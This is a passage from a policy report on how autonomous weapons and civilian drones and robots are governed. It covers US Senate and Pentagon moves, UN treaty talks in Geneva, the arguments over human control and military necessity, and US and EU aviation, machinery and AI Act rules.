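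Congress may write more of the rules itself. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation that would put the existing review process into law. The draft would also specify what human judgment requires: operators must be able to supervise a weapon, end its attack and take manual control, and the weapon must keep records of how it selected targets. If these requirements applied at every moment, they would rule out a drone that attacks after losing its link. The draft would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But it urges the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons, and the administration had proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would oversee their testing.

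On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The command would build and supply drones and other robots across the armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command operating by 1 October.

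The command doesn't fully exist yet. A new unified combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts that Congress will provide it in this year's defence bill. According to the memo Vincent obtained, the defence secretary could delegate existing powers instead. The announced plans don't change the directive's requirements, but a command meant to field many drones quickly would probably send the reviewers far more weapons, or more waiver requests.

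### Two more years of talks in Geneva

The main international talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that international forums still had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The treaty's expert group was working on one. Its draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. In September, 128 countries agreed on a text, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

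The agreed text left open how much human control it required. In a United Nations transcript of the September session, Turkey's delegate said that the text's references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and shouldn't be read as requiring constant direct human control.

The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. It gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. The group is to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. That could be a binding protocol or something weaker. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

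The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block a proposal that most countries support. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favor of a treaty at the conference. The United States and Russia opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations. The General Assembly doesn't need consensus, so supporters could start negotiations there, but probably without the countries that build most of these weapons.

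In another Anews report, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. The mandate is an achievement only in that the talks now have a product and a date, since no country has accepted a new limit on any weapon.

### Prohibition, existing law and military necessity

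The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricts the rest. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) points out that the user of such a weapon probably won't know who or what it will strike, or when and where. The law of war requires attackers to tell civilians from fighters, to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and to take precautions. These are judgments about a particular attack, so it is hard to see how anybody can make them without knowing which attack will happen.

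Campaigners add that countries need to set rules before their armies depend on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns that the weapons could become entrenched in military practice and weaken accountability for unlawful killings. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent because countries agreed on it before the lasers had spread. But armies gave up little by accepting that ban, and autonomy is useful to them in many ways. Inspectors would also struggle to verify a ban on autonomous weapons, since a weapon like the Altius looks the same whether or not a person approves its attacks. Mandatory records of target selection could help after a suspicious strike, if the country involved agreed to hand them over.

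The United States prefers to rely on existing law, supported by national guidance. The law of war already applies to every weapon, and it makes commanders and operators responsible in a way they can't transfer to software. A fixed requirement for human approval could forbid a ship's automatic missile defences while still allowing a careless operator to approve a bad strike. Guidance can also keep up with technology better than a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate. These are good reasons to avoid a rigid definition of human control, but weaker reasons to avoid binding rules altogether, because a government can loosen its guidance whenever it updates it, and one country's directive doesn't bind another's army.

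A separate argument for autonomous weapons is military necessity, because waiting for human approval could put a side at a disadvantage. Suppose ten missiles approach a ship at 300 metres per second and its radar detects them 20 kilometres away. The crew has about 67 seconds, or less than 7 for each missile, so requiring a person to approve every shot could lose the ship. Jamming creates a similar problem for attack drones, because a drone that needs approval cannot attack once the enemy cuts its link to the operator. According to NDTV, the Pentagon expects in its revised targeting doctrine that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

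The missile example is convincing but supports less than its advocates sometimes claim, because it concerns objects that nobody could mistake for civilians for long, in a small area and for a short time. The ICRC's proposal would restrict such weapons without banning them, and the US directive already exempts them from senior review. Speed is a much weaker reason to let software choose which people to attack, since few situations require that choice within 7 seconds. Jamming is a stronger reason, particularly for a country defending itself against a larger army, but letting a drone continue to a target that a person has chosen solves much of the jamming problem. Military necessity also can't justify an attack that the law of war forbids.

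The hardest disagreement is about drones that search for vehicles or soldiers beyond radio range. Limits on where they operate, for how long and against which targets would make them more predictable, and a government could adopt those limits without waiting for a treaty. A treaty would mainly make it harder for governments to abandon the limits during a war, when they would be most tempted to do so.

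### Rules for civilian drones and robots

The default in civil aviation rules is a pilot who can see the drone. In the United States, Part 107 of the aviation regulations, which covers drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms), requires the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight. The pilot must also be able to direct it throughout the flight, which amounts to a human on the loop. A pilot needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly beyond visual line of sight or to fly several drones at once.

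Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025, would replace many individual waivers with standard permits and certificates. It would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), generally flying below 400 feet. The proposal is written for aircraft that mostly fly themselves while a "flight coordinator" monitors them and steps in if necessary. It would also make the company responsible for the whole operation, an approach that suits a learned policy better than a rule written for a person flying the drone by hand.

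The European Union sorts drone flights by risk. Low-risk flights in its "open" category need no authorisation, but the drone must stay within sight. Flights beyond visual line of sight normally fall into the "specific" category, where the operator has to assess the risks and usually obtain an authorisation, though some standard types of flight need only a declaration. EU drone law defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot can't intervene, so a drone that flies itself while a pilot supervises and can override it is not autonomous. Under Pentagon policy, a weapon with the same arrangement is autonomous.

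The EU's common aviation rules don't cover military flights. They also don't cover police, firefighting and search-and-rescue flights that a member state carries out or controls, unless that state chooses to apply them. A fire brigade's drone may therefore face different requirements on either side of a border, which can complicate the response to a flood that affects both countries.

For robots on the ground, the EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027. Machines that move autonomously must have a supervisory function through which a person can stop them remotely or send them to a safe position. An outside body must check systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning for safety functions. That description clearly fits a policy that keeps learning in use, but may not fit one whose weights are frozen. The United States has no comparable approval process for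 robots in general. Its workplace safety agency has no standard specific to robots and relies on general duties and industry standards.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, automatic logging and human oversight. The people overseeing such a system must be able to override it or stop it safely. AI that serves as a safety component of a product can count as high-risk if the product must pass a check by an outside body. AI that sets priorities for emergency services or for treating patients can also count, and software that decides which flood victim a rescue drone reaches first would probably qualify. The original 2024 text set deadlines of August 2026 and August 2027 for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months. The United States has no federal AI law this broad.

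The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the EU's most detailed requirements for human oversight don't apply to weapons. The exemption depends on how a system is used, not on who made it. A company that sells the same search drone to an army and a fire brigade has to meet the Act's requirements for the drones it sells to the fire brigade. If the army later uses its own drone to look for earthquake survivors, the exemption doesn't cover that use.
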